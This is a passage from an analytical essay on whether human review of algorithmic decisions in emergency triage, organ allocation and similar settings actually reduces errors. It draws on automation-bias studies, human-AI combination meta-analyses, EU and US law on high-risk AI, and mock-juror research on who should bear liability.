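Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, as she accepts, but they acted on false information from a control room that other people had designed, in a plant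 whose managers had ignored a recurring fault.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had reportedly been watching a television show, so some of the blame was fair. But people are bad at monitoring a car that nearly always drives itself, and the company had given that job to one person.

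Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often the pattern occurs. After Überlingen, by contrast, a court convicted three managers. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) offers some evidence on how people assign responsibility when an AI agent prescribes a drug. Respondents generally held organizations more responsible than individuals, except when the agent referred the prescription to a clinician for review. A hospital could therefore shift much of the blame onto its staff by adding a review step, even if the step prevented no errors.

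### When reviewers follow bad advice and ignore good advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally roughly 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong, even though the images contained the evidence they needed. Experienced radiologists were less affected but still did much worse than usual.

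Better AI can make human oversight less effective. In a study by Dell'Acqua, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters given higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. It is reasonable to pay less attention to a tool that is usually right, but this leaves reviewers least alert when a rare error occurs.

People also reject advice they should take. The same review cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice, and the Copenhagen dispatchers did little better with alerts than without them. Training people to be more skeptical makes them less likely to accept wrong advice, but it probably also makes them more likely to reject correct advice.

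Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors but overrides 4% of the correct decisions.

| | Algorithm alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's errors that remain | 50 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 4% of 950 = 38 |
| Total errors | 50 (5%) | 68 (6.8%) |

This reviewer wrongly overrides only 4% of the correct outputs but still adds more errors than they remove, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. To break even at that rate of wrongful overrides, the reviewer would have to catch 76% of the errors. Breaking even gets harder as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm erred in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who caught 40% of the errors could wrongly override no more than about 0.4% of the correct outputs.

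A hospital can check whether review reduces errors without knowing either rate. For yes-or-no decisions, it does so only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here, 20 of 58 are right, or 34%. This test assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm, which is often false. If the 20 corrections are missed heart attacks and the 38 wrongful overrides only move people up the queue, the reviewer is well worth having. Wrongful overrides can't be discounted this way in kidney allocation, because each one takes an organ from the person who should have had it.

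### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23.

The result depended on which was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern:

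| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell a machine's good answers from its bad ones only if they are good at the task themselves. This is a problem for anyone who defends delegation by saying that the algorithm is better and then promises a human veto as reassurance. The stronger the evidence that the algorithm is better, the more the veto is likely to reduce accuracy. But advice from the algorithm still helps a hospital that won't delegate. Where the AI was better than people, the two together outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.74.

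The averages warrant some caution. Results varied enormously between experiments, many of which used students or online workers. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose beforehand. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

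A newer analysis makes it less likely that the problem was just weak AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. People working with AI again beat people alone by 0.53 and again fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage. They also left out rule-based aids, so the analysis doesn't cover systems like the match run or TCAS.

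Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. The researchers warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments, but it fits air traffic control, where TCAS takes over one narrow task completely and leaves the rest to people. Explanations are less certain to help. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one.

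### What a reviewer needs

Most obviously, human reviewers need time. A surgeon with an hour to answer an organ offer can read the donor's records, but a pilot with 25 seconds can't check the geometry, which is why pilots are required to obey. If a department gives nurses 20 seconds to approve each suggested triage level, it has in practice delegated the decision to the algorithm, regardless of its official policy.

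It is just as important for reviewers to have information the software lacks, such as a nurse's observation that a patient's skin is gray. A reviewer who only reads the same record usually has nothing to add. Reviewers can also protect their own judgment by writing it down before they see the software's recommendation. This takes longer, but it lets the hospital compare the two.

Reviewers need authority to disagree without punishment, so the reports of possible retaliation over SMART matter. Their authority can also be deliberately greater in one direction. For example, a hospital that fears undertriage could let any nurse raise a patient's priority but ask for a second opinion before lowering it.

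Reviewers probably lack feedback more often than anything else. A triage nurse rarely learns what happened to a patient after the shift, so a nurse who makes bad overrides can keep making them for years with growing confidence. Hospitals could send each nurse a monthly list of their overrides and the outcomes. These lists would also supply the figure for the test above, but only if hospitals are willing to find out that their reviewers make decisions worse.

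In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, Dwork and Minow (2022) warn that human checks can introduce their own errors. They put more weight on outside monitors, regulation and ways for people to get mistakes corrected. An auditor who examines thousands of past cases can find patterns that a nurse can't see when assessing one patient at a time, such as Black patients being rated less urgent than they are.

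### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act lists software that triages emergency patients or evaluates emergency calls as high-risk. Draft guidelines the European Commission published for consultation in 2026 give the example of a system that only prioritizes patients in an emergency department. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), having a clinician review the output doesn't remove the label. A triage tool that also counts as a medical device must satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules.

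The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document them, control the quality of their data and design them for human oversight. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and hospitals must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that oversight reduces errors.

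Most of these duties are not yet in force. The main ones for triage were due in August 2026, but a law published that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. Aviation systems mostly come under aviation law instead. The Act doesn't name organ allocation, and a simple formula may not count as AI.

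An older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives patients some protection. Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. Where such decisions are allowed, people can generally demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. For years, organizations could argue that the article didn't apply because a person made the final decision.

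In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a triage score that nurses almost always accept might be an automated decision too. But the case was about lending, and it is unclear how far the ruling extends to hospitals.

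American law treats human review as a stronger safeguard. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis for its advice and needn't rely mainly on it. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, said in 2022 guidance that clinicians making urgent decisions may not have time for such a review, which counts against exempting emergency tools. The FDA relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, but the statutory condition remains. That condition concerns whether clinicians can check the advice, and the mammogram experiment suggests that many won't check it even when they can.

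Responsibility for American organ policy is split between the transplant network's board, which writes the rules, and the secretary of health and human services, who can make them enforceable or order the network to revise them. Patients can complain to the secretary or sue, as Miriam Holman did over the lung zones. In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant both writes the policy and runs the ranking, so it is clear whom to challenge. UK courts can decide whether the policy is lawful, but they won't normally decide who should have received a particular liver.

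Compensation may become easier to get in Europe. A revised product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. This partly answers Matthias, because a company can owe compensation even if nobody there deserves blame. The claimant still has to show that the software was defective, and a tool that misses 5% of patients may not count as defective if it was advertised with that error rate.

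### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few malpractice cases over AI advice have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had about 2,000 Americans read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and harmed the patient. Participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting an unusual recommendation did not help the doctor in the same way.

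In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 73% when an AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, but the difference from 56% could be chance. A second story, about a missed lung cancer, gave a similar pattern. In the brain-bleed story, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms lowered the 73% to 49%.

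A radiologist who knew these results would hesitate to dismiss any alarm, even from a program whose alarms are usually wrong. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly predicts that doctors may suspend their own judgment to limit their liability, as they already do by ordering unnecessary tests. If the reviewer in the earlier example accepted everything, total errors would fall from 6.8% back to 5%, but the hospital would be paying for a reviewer who only took the blame.

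These participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate, while real jurors hear experts from both sides. Most malpractice claims are also settled or dropped without a jury verdict. But doctors and insurers act on what they expect a jury to do, so even a mistaken belief about jurors can change how doctors use AI.

### The user, the institution or the public body

Making the user responsible gives them a reason to pay attention, and it is right when a nurse ignores a patient who is visibly collapsing. Patients also like to know that a particular person is looking after them. But the nurse can't retrain the model, change the threshold or hire more staff. Someone who will be blamed but can't fix the cause has good reason to follow the safest-looking advice and keep quiet about near misses, so nobody learns about the fault.

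The operating institution can do all the things the nurse can't. A hospital that pays for every patient its system misses, whether the nurse or the software made the mistake, has a reason to find out which of them makes more mistakes. It also has no reason to use an override to avoid blame. But it may count only the errors that lead to lawsuits. The Connecticut hospitals earned more after introducing triage software, and a patient who waited too long but recovered is unlikely to sue. Institutional liability therefore works better if an outside body measures and publishes the misses.

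Neither nurses nor hospitals should answer for the choice between longevity and waiting time, because they didn't make it. If a public body owns the rule, patients know where to object, and a correction reaches everyone, as the restored waiting time did. That should help trust if the body explains itself and changes the rule when it is wrong. The slow response to objections about the liver score shows that such changes may take too long. Deadlines for answering objections would probably do more than liability to prevent these delays, because lawsuits put less pressure on public bodies than on hospitals.

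The three can also be combined, and a no-fault fund would spare victims from working out which of them failed. Hospitals could pay into the fund each time they use a tool, and it would compensate patients the tool misjudged. A flat fee would give a careless hospital no reason to improve, so the fee should rise with the number of patients the hospital misses. For organs, the fund could pay only people who were mistakenly skipped or misranked, not everyone who goes without a transplant.
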